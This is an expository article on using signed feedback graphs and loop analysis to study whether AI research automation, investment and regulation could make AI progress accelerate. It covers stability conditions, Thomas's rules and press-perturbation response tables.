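# Signed feedback graphs of AI research automation, investment and regulation

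## Signed graphs and the four variables of the AI economy

A signed feedback graph shows how the variables of a system affect each other. An arrow from one variable to another has a plus sign if increasing the first raises the second, and a minus sign if it lowers the second. The graph leaves out how strong the effects are. Ecologists use these graphs to study food webs, and economists use them to study markets. They can also represent a current argument about artificial intelligence. AI systems now help write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors. AI sales also bring in revenue, which companies spend on more computing power ("compute") to make better AI. If both effects are real, can we conclude from their directions alone that AI progress will accelerate?

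### Links, loops and equilibria

An arrow is a *link*, the direct effect of one variable on another while everything else stays fixed. The link from foxes to rabbits is negative because foxes eat rabbits, and the link from rabbits to foxes is positive because rabbits feed foxes. A variable can also have a *self-effect*, which is its effect on its own rate of change. Rabbits have a negative self-effect when crowding slows their breeding, and a bank balance has a positive one when it earns interest.

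Links that lead back to their starting point form a loop, and the loop's sign is the product of their signs. A *balancing loop* has a negative product, so it counteracts a change. Foxes and rabbits form one, because more rabbits lead to more foxes (plus) and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits (minus). A *reinforcing loop* has a positive product, so it amplifies a change. Its links can all be negative, as when two species compete for the same food and each reduces the other's numbers. If one species grows, its rival shrinks, which leaves more food for the first and lets it grow further.

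A reinforcing loop can level off instead of growing without limit. The electrical engineer Mason (1953) showed in *Some Properties of Signal Flow Graphs* that a loop which returns a fraction *g* of a signal to its starting point multiplies the signal by 1/(1 − *g*). If half comes back each time, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to 2. If nine tenths come back, the signal grows tenfold and then stops growing. The sum becomes unlimited only when *g* reaches one. These loops all have a plus sign but differ in *loop strength*, the product of the sizes of the links round the loop.

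The method also needs an *equilibrium*, a state in which the effects on each variable cancel out, so nothing changes. A *pulse perturbation* is a brief disturbance, such as a hard winter that kills a tenth of the rabbits, and the question is whether the numbers recover. For some graphs, the signs alone guarantee that they do. A *press perturbation* is a lasting disturbance, and the aim is to predict which species become more numerous and which less. *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling* (Justus, 2006) gives the example of a lake that starts to receive a nutrient at a higher constant rate, after which the fish populations settle at new sizes.

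Justus also points out that the calculation strictly holds only infinitesimally close to the equilibrium, because it replaces every curve with a straight line at that point. Users of the method tend to overlook this limit, but a real frost or drought pushes the system beyond it. This is a serious worry for AI because the changes people care about are large.

### The graph

Capabilities, revenue and spending in AI all keep rising, with no sign of levelling off, but their growth rates can hold steady. The natural equilibrium is therefore a *steady growth path*, on which each quantity grows at a constant rate. This is why three of the four variables below are growth rates.

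| Variable | What it measures | Direct effect on others | Self-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, capability | growth rate of AI capability | raises R, raises G | contested |
| R, revenue | growth rate of revenue from AI | raises K | minus |
| K, compute spending | growth rate of spending on compute | raises A | minus |
| G, restriction | severity of legal and official limits on developing, deploying or powering AI | lowers A | minus |

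A plus from A to R thus means that faster progress makes revenue grow faster. The negative self-effects of R and K reflect the assumption that a burst of growth fades unless something renews it, as sellers run out of new customers and builders run out of chips, power and credit. Restriction also damps itself if rules lapse or enforcement weakens once pressure eases.

Restriction is a level because a rule limits speed for as long as it is in force. The model assumes that restriction responds to the *pace* of capability growth, though governments might well respond to how capable AI has become. Capability climbs without end on a steady growth path, so if restriction responded to capability itself, it would climb too, and there would be no equilibrium to analyse.

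The graph has two loops. The *investment loop* goes from A to R to K and back to A, with three plus signs, so it is reinforcing. The *regulation loop* goes from A to G and back, with one plus and one minus, so it is balancing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw the investment loop as a directed graph in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from capabilities to output to compute and back to capabilities. They note that "output" can mean a whole economy's GDP or one AI firm's revenue, and they regard the single-firm effect as clearly under way already. Their diagrams leave out regulation, but they discuss it as something that could slow deployment even if the technical conditions for acceleration hold.

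Each missing arrow in the graph is also a claim that a direct effect is zero. *Qualitative Economics and the Stability of Equilibrium* (Quirk and Ruppert, 1965) explicitly treats zero as a sign, equal in standing to plus and minus. Four variables allow sixteen direct effects, counting self-effects, and the graph includes nine. It has no arrow from revenue to restriction, although a rich industry could lobby against rules, and none from compute spending to restriction, although data centres could themselves provoke opposition. Adding one arrow can create a new feedback loop and change the conclusions drawn from the graph.

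### The contested self-effect

Eight of the nine effects have a definite sign. Most of the argument about AI acceleration is about the ninth, the effect of capability growth on itself, and a little algebra makes the disagreement precise.

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that recent work applies to AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation and the way automation alters it. If capability means the efficiency with which AI uses compute, Jones's equation in terms of growth rates reads:

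proportional change in A per year = λ × (growth rate of research labour) − β × A

The number λ measures how much a larger workforce helps. It is at most one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β is positive and stands for diminishing returns, since a field that advances faster uses up its easy ideas faster. With human researchers alone, the effect of A on itself is −β, which is negative.

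Now let AI do all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so research labour grows at the growth rate of compute *plus* A. Substituting gives:

proportional change in A per year = λ × (growth rate of research compute) + (λ − β) × A

Full automation adds λ to the self-effect, and partial automation would add less. If β is larger than λ, the sign stays negative. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, for instance, capability eventually grows exactly as fast as compute. If λ is larger, the sign becomes positive and progress keeps accelerating, even with a fixed stock of chips. The model then has no steady growth path unless something else, such as restriction, slows growth. Ord cautions that the equation tracks efficiency and leaves out gains in intelligence, so it may understate what automated research can do.

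Cunningham and colleagues express the same crux as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that a one percent change in another causes. Suppose the stock of algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent. If the yearly flow of improvements then rises by more than one percent, with outside inputs fixed, growth speeds up by itself. If the flow rises by less, growth slows toward zero. Both cases are compatible with a plus sign on every arrow in their basic diagram, so the directions in the opening question cannot settle which one holds. Working with growth rates moves the threshold from one to zero, which makes the question one about sign, but it is no easier to answer because finding the sign of λ − β still means comparing two magnitudes.

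### Three meanings of "acceleration"

Even if the sign were known to be positive, the word "accelerate" would still be ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means that the pace of progress rises and then stays at the higher level. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, cite the Industrial Revolution, which raised the world's economic growth from near zero to over two percent a year. People use the word even more loosely for a one-off gain that leaves capability higher than it would otherwise be but growing at its old rate.

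A stronger sense is a growth rate that keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek call this a "Type I growth explosion", following Aghion, Jones and Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Cunningham and colleagues call it *self-sustaining acceleration* when it happens with all outside inputs fixed. The strongest sense, Trammell and Korinek's "Type II", is growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this case, although many writers use the phrase for any dramatic speed-up.

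Doubling times show the difference. If capability doubles every year, growth is exponential and nothing is accelerating in any of these senses. If the doubling time drops to six months and stays there, the pace has reached a higher level. If successive doublings take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the growth rate rises without limit, but so does the total time the doublings take, so capability is still finite on every future date. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when the mathematical model reaches infinity.

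Ord criticises much recent modelling for conflating the last two cases. The usual equations make the rate of progress proportional to some power of capability, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Other equations that seem just as reasonable give a growth rate that rises forever without capability ever becoming infinite.

Readers need not take the infinity literally. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. The curve may describe events well for a while, but the usual interpretation is that some limit missing from the model takes effect before the predicted date.

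A signed graph is suited to the first of these senses, in which capability growth settles at a higher value after a lasting push. The second would show up as instability, with a small rise in A growing instead of dying away, and the signs can sometimes rule that out. The third depends on the shape of the curve far from any equilibrium, and a signed graph gives no information about that.

### Where the method came from

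Researchers in several fields discovered the idea separately. Justus traces the link between arrow diagrams and the algebra of simultaneous equations to work by the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. Mason rediscovered it while studying circuits, and distinguished feedback paths, which can be followed repeatedly, from cascade paths, which can be followed only once. Economists came to it because they were often sure of the direction of a price or tax's effect but unsure of its size. Paul Samuelson warned in 1947 that signs would be of limited use beyond simple cases, but Kelvin Lancaster gave conditions in 1962 under which they do determine the direction of a response. The ecologist Richard Levins developed the method independently in 1974, named it *loop analysis*, and applied it to biological communities.

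Levins had explained some years earlier why he wanted such a tool. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) wrote that a faithful model of an ecosystem might take a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each occupy a scientist for a lifetime. Even if a computer could solve the equations, the solution would mean nothing to the person reading it. Modellers want generality, realism and precision, but he thought they could not have all three in full. Fishery biologists gave up generality to make exact predictions about particular stocks, while physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. Levins gave up precision because he ultimately cared about qualitative results, and a conclusion that depends only on the directions of effects holds for every system with the same directions.

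Vague models can still mislead, so Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. He also gave an example of a result that does not hold across models. In a standard equation for population growth, a species that breeds faster ends up with a smaller average population, but adding one term for outside predators can reverse the result.

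Signed graphs are also practical, because the signs of interactions are easier to determine than their strengths. Justus (2005) points out in *Qualitative Scientific Modeling and Loop Analysis* that a community of *n* species has *n*² possible interactions, and that measuring each would take many experiments. Anyone who knows which animal eats which, however, can fill in the signs. Strengths are similarly hard to measure in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute the laboratories spend on running AI models for research. The estimates they collect for yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending partly on the scale of the models and on how much of the development process the estimate covers.

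The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that a qualitative test can show that a model conflicts with the data but not how well it explains them. In their example from evolution, a test of directions might show that natural selection helped shape a trait, but not whether selection was enough to account for it. Justus replies that numerical data often don't exist and that some subjects are qualitative by nature. This is a fair defence of the method in general, but he concedes that some disputes do need numbers. The dispute over AI acceleration looks like one of them, because it is mainly about whether automation helps research enough to outrun diminishing returns.

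## What can be proved from signs alone

Some questions about the AI graph can be answered from signs alone, though not whether automation outweighs diminishing returns. Writing the graph as a matrix, a square table of direct effects, helps show which questions can be answered this way. Each cell holds the effect of its column's variable on its row's variable.

| Effect on | of A (capability) | of R (revenue) | of K (compute spending) | of G (restriction) |
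|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −a | 0 | + | − |
| R | + | −r | 0 | 0 |
| K | 0 | + | −k | 0 |
| G | + | 0 | 0 | −d |

The letters a, r, k and d measure how strongly each variable damps itself. The last three are positive by assumption. The sign of a is contested, and it is positive only if diminishing returns dominate.

A loop is a chain of effects in the matrix that returns to its start. Each self-effect is a loop of one link. The investment loop has three links and strength V. The regulation loop has two links and a negative strength, −W.

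### Feedback at each level

A graph with several loops needs some way to add them up. Levins's answer, as Justus sets it out, was to define feedback at each *level*. Level 1 concerns variables singly, level 2 concerns them in pairs, and so on up to the whole system. To find the feedback at level *k*, take every set of loops that share no variable and together contain exactly *k* variables. Multiply the strengths within each set, reverse the sign if the set has an even number of loops, and add up the results:

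F_k = sum of (−1)^(m+1) × (product of the strengths of m separate loops containing k variables in all)

Two balancing loops both oppose change, but their strengths are negative, so multiplying them gives a positive number. The sign reversal makes that number negative.

The AI graph has four levels:

| Level | Feedback |
|---|---|
| 1 | −(a + r + k + d) |
| 2 | −W − (ar + ak + ad + rk + rd + kd) |
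| 3 | V − W(r + k) − (ark + ard + akd + rkd) |
| 4 | Vd − Wrk − arkd |

If a is positive, every term is negative except the two that contain V. The investment loop first appears at level 3, because it contains three variables, and appears again at level 4, combined with the self-damping of restriction.

These sums determine whether an equilibrium is stable. A small disturbance near equilibrium is a mixture of patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate, sometimes while oscillating. The equilibrium is stable if they all shrink. Finding the growth rates means solving a polynomial equation, but the Routh–Hurwitz test shows whether they are all negative without solving it. Levins rewrote the test as two conditions on loops. Feedback must be negative at every level, and feedback at lower levels must be strong enough relative to feedback at higher levels. For three variables, Justus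 gives the second condition as F₁F₂ + F₃ > 0. Larger systems need longer inequalities of the same kind.

The first condition, negative feedback at every level, isn't enough by itself. It prevents a disturbance from growing steadily, but the disturbance can still swing back and forth more and more widely. The second condition rules that out. Kinkhabwala also makes this point in *Implications of Network Topology on Stability*, which writes the test as products of non-overlapping loops.

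For example, in a model without restriction where A, R and K each damp themselves with strength one, F₁ and F₂ are both −3 and F₃ is V − 1. The first condition requires V to be less than one, the same threshold as in Mason's formula, and the second then holds automatically. If all three investment links have a strength of 0.9, V is about 0.73 and the system is stable, but at 1.1, V is about 1.33 and a disturbance grows.

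Reversing one of the three signs makes the loop balancing. F₃ becomes −V − 1, which is negative at any strength, so the first condition always holds. But the second condition becomes 9 − V − 1 > 0, so the system is unstable once V exceeds eight. The loop then overcorrects. The effect of a rise comes back round as a downward push that is too large and too late, and each swing is wider than the one before.

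Restriction changes the threshold for the investment loop. With all four variables damping themselves at strength one, the full AI graph is stable exactly when V is less than 1 + W. The investment links of 1.1 that caused a runaway are therefore harmless if the regulation loop has a strength of 0.5. For other amounts of damping, negative feedback at level 4 requires

V/(rk) < a + W/d

The left side is how much a lasting rise in capability growth reinforces itself through revenue and compute spending. The right side is how much diminishing returns and restriction counteract that rise. The signs alone do not determine which side is larger.

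### Graphs that are stable at any strength

For some graphs the inequalities hold automatically. A graph is *sign-stable* if it returns to equilibrium after a small shock whatever the sizes of its links, as long as their signs stay the same. The economists Quirk and Ruppert were the first to find out which graphs have this property. In the version that Justus gives, every variable damps itself, and the graph is then sign-stable if and only if it meets two conditions:

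- No two variables form a reinforcing loop, so they may not both help each other or both harm each other.
- No loop has three or more links, whatever its sign.

The AI graph meets the first condition, since its only loop of two links is the balancing one between capability and restriction. It fails the second because of the investment loop. If that loop were cut, for example because compute spending no longer responded to revenue or extra compute no longer sped up progress, the remaining graph would pass, provided that A damps itself. Capability growth would then return to its old rate after a small shock, however strongly AI progress raised revenue or provoked regulation. This result follows from the signs alone, but it assumes away both effects that people expect to cause acceleration.

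The second condition forbids long balancing loops too. Gibson (2015), in *Sign Stability via Root Locus Analysis*, explains why by tracking the growth rates of the patterns as a loop gets stronger. These rates are complex numbers, whose real part gives growth or decay and whose imaginary part gives the speed of the swings. As the loop strengthens, the rates move outward from a common centre in evenly spaced directions, one for each link. In a balancing loop of two links, one rate moves straight up and the other straight down, so neither crosses into the half of the plane where disturbances grow. With three or more links, at least one rate always moves towards that half, so the loop may be harmless when weak but becomes unstable at some finite strength.

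The regulation loop passes the test only because the graph lets restriction act directly on capability growth. Suppose governments instead limited how fast companies could build data centres. The loop would then run from capability to restriction to compute spending and back to capability. It would still be balancing, but because it would have three links, the signs alone would no longer guarantee the result, which would depend on the magnitudes of the effects.

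Gibson also states a version of the theorem that doesn't require every variable to damp itself. Self-effects may be zero, so long as none is positive, at least one is negative, and the determinant of the matrix isn't zero. This version holds for almost all link sizes, not all. With the investment loop cut, the AI graph therefore remains stable even if automation exactly cancels diminishing returns. If A has a positive self-effect of size s, stability is no longer guaranteed, but restriction may still limit growth. The pair is stable if s is less than d, meaning that restriction fades faster than capability growth feeds itself, and s × d is less than W, meaning that the regulation loop is strong enough.

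Signs can also prove instability. The links between A, R and K are all positive, and *Sign properties of Metzler matrices with applications* (Briat, 2015) studies matrices of exactly this type. They are sign-stable only if there are no loops between variables. If every variable damps itself, some choice of strengths makes the system stable, because the links between variables can be made weak enough. If even one variable does not damp itself, no choice of strengths makes the system stable. Without restriction, the investment loop therefore has no stable steady growth path at any strength if A's effect on itself is zero or positive. If that effect is negative, stability depends on the strengths. Restriction adds a negative link, so the impossibility result no longer applies.

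For most real systems, signs alone don't settle whether the system is stable. Justus considers the Quirk–Ruppert conditions extremely implausible for ecological communities, since they exclude competitors, species that help each other, and any species that breeds better in larger groups. Dambacher, Luh and colleagues (2003) objected in *Qualitative Stability and Ambiguity in Model Ecosystems* that classifying a system only as sign-stable or not leaves it unclear how likely the system is to be stable. Failing the sign-stability test doesn't show that a system is unstable. The AI graph fails it whether the investment links are 0.9 or 1.1, but runs away only when they are 1.1.

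Weaker guarantees hold for large networks. *Local sign stability and its implications for spectra of sparse random graphs* (Valigi, Neri and Cammarota, 2023) studies large random networks in which each variable interacts with only a few others. Such networks contain loops, so they aren't sign-stable. But if every interaction is either one-way or predator-prey, and the number of short loops doesn't increase with the size of the network, then a fixed amount of self-damping keeps a network of any size stable. This no longer holds if a sizeable share of the interactions are mutual help or competition. An AI graph with many companies, chip makers and investors would have plenty of both.

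### Loops needed for several equilibria or for oscillation

Stability concerns how a system behaves near one equilibrium, but a system can have several. The AI economy, for example, might have a slow growth path with little investment and a fast one with a lot. In the early 1980s, the biologist René Thomas proposed two rules that connect such possibilities to the signs of feedback loops.

Thomas's first rule is that a system can have several equilibria only if it contains a reinforcing loop. In *The Planar Case of Thomas' Positive Circuits Conjecture*, Katz (2025) traces the rule to Delbrück's suggestion in the late 1940s that mutual inhibition could explain why cells with the same genes settle into different types. If two genes suppress each other, whichever becomes more active keeps the other suppressed, so there are two possible resting states.

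*Graphic requirements for multistationarity* (Soulé, 2003) gives a general proof for systems of differential equations, using a theorem economists developed to show when the prices of goods determine wages and rents. Roughly, if no reinforcing loop appears anywhere in the range of possible states, no two states can have the same rates of change, so at most one can be an equilibrium, where all rates are zero. The proof doesn't cover borderline cases, such as a continuous line of equilibria, or ranges with edges. Soulé gives an example with no reinforcing loop and two equilibria, both on the edge where one variable is zero. This exception could matter for restriction, which can't fall below zero.

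Thomas's second rule is that lasting oscillation requires a balancing loop of two or more links. *Attractors in coherent systems of differential equations* (2007) proved this by showing that a system without balancing loops between its variables has no repeating cycle that attracts nearby states. Earlier papers often cited as proofs covered only a narrower class of systems.

Both rules can exclude some kinds of behaviour. If A always damps itself, cutting the investment loop leaves the AI graph with no reinforcing loop, so away from the edge it has at most one steady growth path. Cutting the regulation loop leaves the graph with no balancing loop between variables, so any lasting boom-and-bust cycle must come from something the graph omits.

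Neither rule works in reverse. Thomas himself described the loops as necessary but not sufficient, and *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) stresses that the proof of the first rule gives no information about sufficiency. For example, if every link in the investment loop is linear, so that doubling the cause always doubles the effect, the graph has only one equilibrium apart from borderline cases, despite its reinforcing loop. Two stable growth paths would need nonlinear links. Revenue might respond weakly to slow AI progress, strongly to moderate progress and weakly again once every customer has bought in.

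The first rule also excludes little in systems where reinforcing loops are very common. *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* (2018) points out that any reversible chemical reaction creates such a loop, as does any reaction between two molecules. Nearly every realistic chemical network therefore satisfies the rule, so the rule usually excludes nothing. The same applies to the AI graph as long as the investment loop is intact.

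The regulation loop makes oscillation possible, but whether it occurs depends on strengths and speeds, not just signs. For example, we can add a weak regulation loop, with a strength of 0.1, to the earlier runaway case with investment links of 1.1, and have restriction fade a hundred times more slowly than the other variables. Feedback is then negative at level 4 but positive at level 3, which produces a growing oscillation. Capability growth surges, restriction slowly builds up and pushes growth far down, and then restriction takes so long to fade that the next surge is bigger. Explicit delays between cause and effect can produce similar swings.

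### An industry that never rests

All of this assumes an equilibrium, which Justus regards as a serious limit on loop analysis. Ecologists concentrated on equilibrium models in the 1960s and 1970s, but later recognised that models without an equilibrium describe many ecosystems better. Loop analysis can't be applied to those models. An ever-growing industry also seems to lack an equilibrium, so the AI graph uses growth rates for A, R and K.

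We can test whether that solution holds in actual equations with a smaller model that has two stocks: S, the quality of AI software, and H, the quality of the hardware it runs on. Better hardware speeds up software research by making experiments cheaper, and better software speeds up hardware research by helping to design chips. Each stock also affects its own progress through diminishing returns.

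In symbols, let S improve each year by an amount proportional to

(outside inputs) × S^(1 − β_S) × H^(φ_S)

and let H improve by the same formula with S and H exchanged. Outside inputs, such as human researchers, grow at a constant rate e. The number β_S measures diminishing returns in software, and φ_S is the elasticity of software progress with respect to hardware.

Dividing the yearly improvement by S gives the growth rate of software, g_S. It is proportional to (outside inputs) × S^(−β_S) × H^(φ_S). The proportional change in a product of powers is the sum of the proportional changes in its parts, each multiplied by its power, so

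change in g_S per year = g_S × (e − β_S g_S + φ_S g_H)

change in g_H per year = g_H × (e − β_H g_H + φ_H g_S)

The equations no longer contain the ever-growing stocks S and H, only their growth rates. The equations have the form of the Lotka–Volterra model, which Valigi and colleagues use for populations of interacting species. The growth rates correspond to the populations, e to the rate at which a small population breeds, β to crowding, and φ to the help each species gets from the other.

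Two species that help each other form a reinforcing loop of two links, which the Quirk–Ruppert condition forbids. TIEE's *Creating Qualitative Models in the Classroom Setting*, a teaching guide for ecologists, explains that such a pair is unstable unless self-regulation or other parts of the system hold it back. Here diminishing returns provide the self-regulation. A steady path with positive growth exists, and is stable, only if

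β_S × β_H > φ_S × φ_H

or, in words, if the two fields' diminishing returns multiply to more than their help for each other does. Models with many sectors have a similar but more complicated condition.

### The same signs, with and without a steady path

Let β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and e = 2% a year. The β values are in line with estimates discussed below, alongside other growth models, but e and the φ values are only illustrative. Setting φ_S = φ_H gives the following steady growth rates.

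| Both φ | φ_S φ_H ÷ β_S β_H | Software growth per year | Hardware growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.44 | 0.97 | 200% | 450% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | no steady path | no steady path |

The second column is the fraction of a change in one field's growth that returns to it through the other field. At φ = 0.4 this fraction is 0.8, so by Mason's formula the loop multiplies the original change by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. At φ = 0.5 the fraction exceeds 1. The algebra still produces an equilibrium, but both its growth rates are negative, and growth rates that start out positive rise without limit instead of reaching it.

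Yet the signed graph is the same in the last three rows. Software and hardware help each other, and each damps itself. Knowing every sign is therefore not enough to tell whether AI progress would settle at 30% a year or accelerate forever. Even among the stable cases, increasing φ from 0.4 to 0.44 raises software growth more than sixfold.

The signs also give no information about timing, which matters just as much. In the unstable case, if software starts out growing at 30% a year and hardware at 64%, both growth rates take about 14 years to double and reach infinity after about 33. The stable case is equally slow. If a shock raises both growth rates by the same small proportion, the excess shrinks at the rate e, whatever the values of β and φ. If e is 2% a year, the excess takes about 35 years to halve. An observer might therefore struggle to tell a stable industry from an unstable one for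 a decade or more. Justus warns that a system can be stable in theory but return to equilibrium too slowly for the result to be of any use.

Justus also worries that loop analysis strictly covers only infinitesimal shocks. An older technique, Lyapunov's direct method, also works for large ones. It requires a quantity that behaves like energy, falling steadily until the system comes to rest. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2023) notes that no general recipe exists for finding one, but a standard choice is available for Lotka–Volterra equations. For two fields that help each other, this choice works whenever β_S β_H exceeds φ_S φ_H. Growth then returns to the steady path from any positive starting point, however large the shock. However, this argument relies on the exact form of the equations, including constant values of β and φ.

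Working in growth rates therefore only partly answers the equilibrium objection. A growing industry can have the kind of equilibrium the method needs, but the signs don't guarantee it. Outside inputs must also grow steadily. If they stop growing in the stable case, e is zero and the only equilibrium is zero growth. If they surge for a few years and then stall, the industry may be far from any steady path for the whole period.

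## Predicting the effect of a lasting push

Suppose the AI economy has a stable steady growth path. A government then passes a law that stays in force, or cheap credit lets companies expand their data centres faster year after year. Either change is a press perturbation, a lasting push that should move the economy to a new steady path. We can often use the signs in the graph to predict which growth rates will be higher on the new path and which will be lower, but the predictions aren't always the ones we would expect.

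A model of plants and herbivores in the tutorial for *Loop Analyst*, a program that does these calculations, shows why. The plants damp their own growth and feed the herbivores. The herbivores eat the plants and don't directly affect their own growth. If a farmer starts fertilising the plants every year, the number of plants eventually returns to its old level. The herbivores' growth depends only on the supply of plants, so their numbers can hold steady only when the plants are at that level. The herbivores multiply until they eat all the extra growth. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, use the term *perfect adaptation* for a variable's return to exactly its old value while the push continues. Bacteria do something similar when they adjust to a lasting change in the chemicals around them.

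### The press formula

The same reasoning works for the AI graph, but it needs a letter for each link as well as each self-effect. Let a, b, c and d be the self-damping of A, R, K and G (capability, revenue, compute spending and restriction). The letters r and k, which stood for self-damping earlier, now stand for links:

| Link | Strength |
|---|---|
| A raises R | r |
| R raises K | i |
| K raises A | k |
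| A raises G | p |
| G lowers A | g |

The investment loop therefore has strength rik, and the regulation loop has strength −gp.

Now push on restriction. An outside event, such as an accident that permanently shifts public opinion, adds one unit a year to the rate at which restriction grows. At the new equilibrium, the effects on each variable must cancel again. If A, R, K and G stand for the *changes* from the old equilibrium, this gives four equations:

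aA = kK − gG

bR = rA

cK = iR

dG = pA + 1

The second and third equations give K = (ri/bc) × A, and the fourth gives G = (pA + 1)/d. Substituting both into the first gives the effect on capability growth:

A = −gbc / D, where D = d(abc − rik) + gpbc

Each part of this answer corresponds to a feature of the graph. −g is the path from G to A. b and c are the self-damping of R and K, the two variables not on that path. D is the whole system's feedback at level 4, with its sign reversed.

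Levins showed that every response has this form. In words, the formula that Justus gives is:

response = sum over all paths from the pushed variable to the responding variable of (product of the links on the path) × (feedback of the variables off the path) ÷ (feedback of the whole system)

"Feedback" here means feedback at the highest level, which involves every variable in the set. If the path passes through every variable, the feedback of the rest counts as −1. For a variable's response to a push on itself, the path has no links and its product counts as 1. For the push on G, the path to A has product −g, the feedback of R and K is −bc, and the feedback of the whole system is −D. The result is (−g)(−bc)/(−D), or −gbc/D, as before.

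The formula comes from Cramer's rule, which expresses each unknown in a set of linear equations as one determinant divided by another. A determinant is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column of a matrix. Following the entries of a product from variable to variable leads back to the start, so each product corresponds to a set of separate loops that together cover all the variables. The denominator is therefore the feedback of the whole system. In the numerator, the push replaces one column of the matrix, which turns one loop in each product into a path from the pushed variable to the responding one. The variables not on the path must still lie on loops, which give the feedback of the rest of the system. *On non-monotonic steady state response curves* (Yu and Sontag, 2026) sets out this matching term by term.

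When the farmer fertilises the plants, the only variable off the path is the herbivores. They have no self-effect, so their feedback is zero, which makes the plants' response zero too.

### The response table

Doing the same for pushes on A, R and K fills in a response table, with a column for each pushed variable and a row for each responding one. (*Loop Analyst* swaps the rows and columns.) Dividing the expression in brackets by D gives the size of the response.

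| Response of | Push on A | Push on R | Push on K | Push on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + (bcd) | + (ikd) | + (kbd) | − (gbc) |
| R | + (rcd) | + (c(ad + gp)) | + (rkd) | − (grc) |
| K | + (rid) | + (i(ad + gp)) | + (b(ad + gp)) | − (gri) |
| G | + (pbc) | + (pik) | + (pkb) | ? (abc − rik) |

If the system is stable and a is positive, fifteen of the sixteen signs are the same whatever the strengths of the arrows. A lasting push on capability, revenue or compute spending raises all four variables. For example, cheaper credit for data centres makes capability and revenue grow faster and also leads to tighter restriction, even though the graph has no arrow from K to G. A lasting push on restriction slows the growth of capability, revenue and compute spending, but the sign of its effect on restriction itself depends on the strengths of the arrows.

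The AI graph has so few arrows that fifteen of its sixteen signs are certain. By comparison, *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems* (Dambacher, Li and Rossignol, 2003) works through a five-variable plankton model in which only eight of the 25 signs are certain. For five others, the formula has as many positive terms as negative ones.

Yu and Sontag give a rule for finding the uncertain entries without algebra, provided that every variable damps itself. The numerator of a response contains terms of both signs exactly when two paths of opposite sign lead from the push to the responding variable, or when a reinforcing loop shares no variable with a path from the push to the responding variable. The AI graph has only one reinforcing loop, the investment loop, which contains A, R and K. A path that avoids all three can only begin and end at G, so the only uncertain entry is G's response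 to a push on G.

The pluses in the top row also depend on d, the rate at which restriction fades by itself. If rules never lapse, d is zero, and so are the first three entries in that row. A breakthrough, a new market or cheap credit would speed up capability growth for a while, but restriction would keep tightening until growth was back at its old rate. Capability growth would adapt perfectly, as the fertilised plants do, because restriction would act on it as the herbivores act on the plants.

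### What stability adds

The signs in the table come from the numerators and are correct only if D is positive. The signs of the links do not guarantee this, so without further information the signs of all sixteen responses are uncertain.

If we assume the system is stable, D must be positive. *Qualitative Economics and the Scope of the Correspondence Principle* (Quirk, Maybee and Bassett, 1968) compares predictions from signs alone with predictions that also assume stability. The correspondence principle is Samuelson's idea that we can learn something about how an economy responds to change from the fact that it is stable. The paper found the principle particularly important in the Morishima case, where the variables form two groups and each variable can raise only those in its own group and lower only those in the other. The AI graph without restriction is a simple example, since A, R and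 K all belong to one group, and stability then makes all nine responses positive. Adding restriction breaks this pattern, because A raises G while G lowers A, but stability still fixes fifteen of the sixteen signs.

The table assumes that the variables settle at a new equilibrium. People who expect AI progress to run away don't think there is one, so they can accept every arrow in the graph without accepting any entry in the table. The table therefore can't be used to argue against them.

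The disagreement about whether automation outweighs diminishing returns matters less here. If automation does outweigh them, a is zero or negative. If D is positive, bc(ad + gp) must be larger than rikd, so ad + gp is positive and the three entries that contain it keep their plus signs. The last entry, abc − rik, whose sign was in doubt, is negative because a is not positive. So if the economy is stable despite a self-effect that feeds growth, all sixteen signs are fixed.

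Justus adds that the push must go from one constant level to another. Many real pushes don't, because legislators phase in, amend and suspend rules, and credit conditions change from year to year. The formula can still give an approximate answer for a push that only grows, if the push is treated as a series of steps and the system would settle after each one. The steps must also be small, because the formula replaces curves with straight lines.

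### How a new rule can end with less restriction

The minus sign in the last entry means that a lasting push towards more restriction leaves *less* restriction in total. This is counterintuitive, so a numerical example follows. The strengths in this and later examples don't come from data and only show what a graph with these signs can do.

Let a, b, c, d, g and p all equal one. D is then 2 − rik, and the system is stable as long as rik is below two. A push on G that would raise restriction by one unit if capability growth didn't respond has these effects:

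| Investment loop (rik) | D | Change in capability growth | Change in total restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −10 | −9 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | unstable | unstable |

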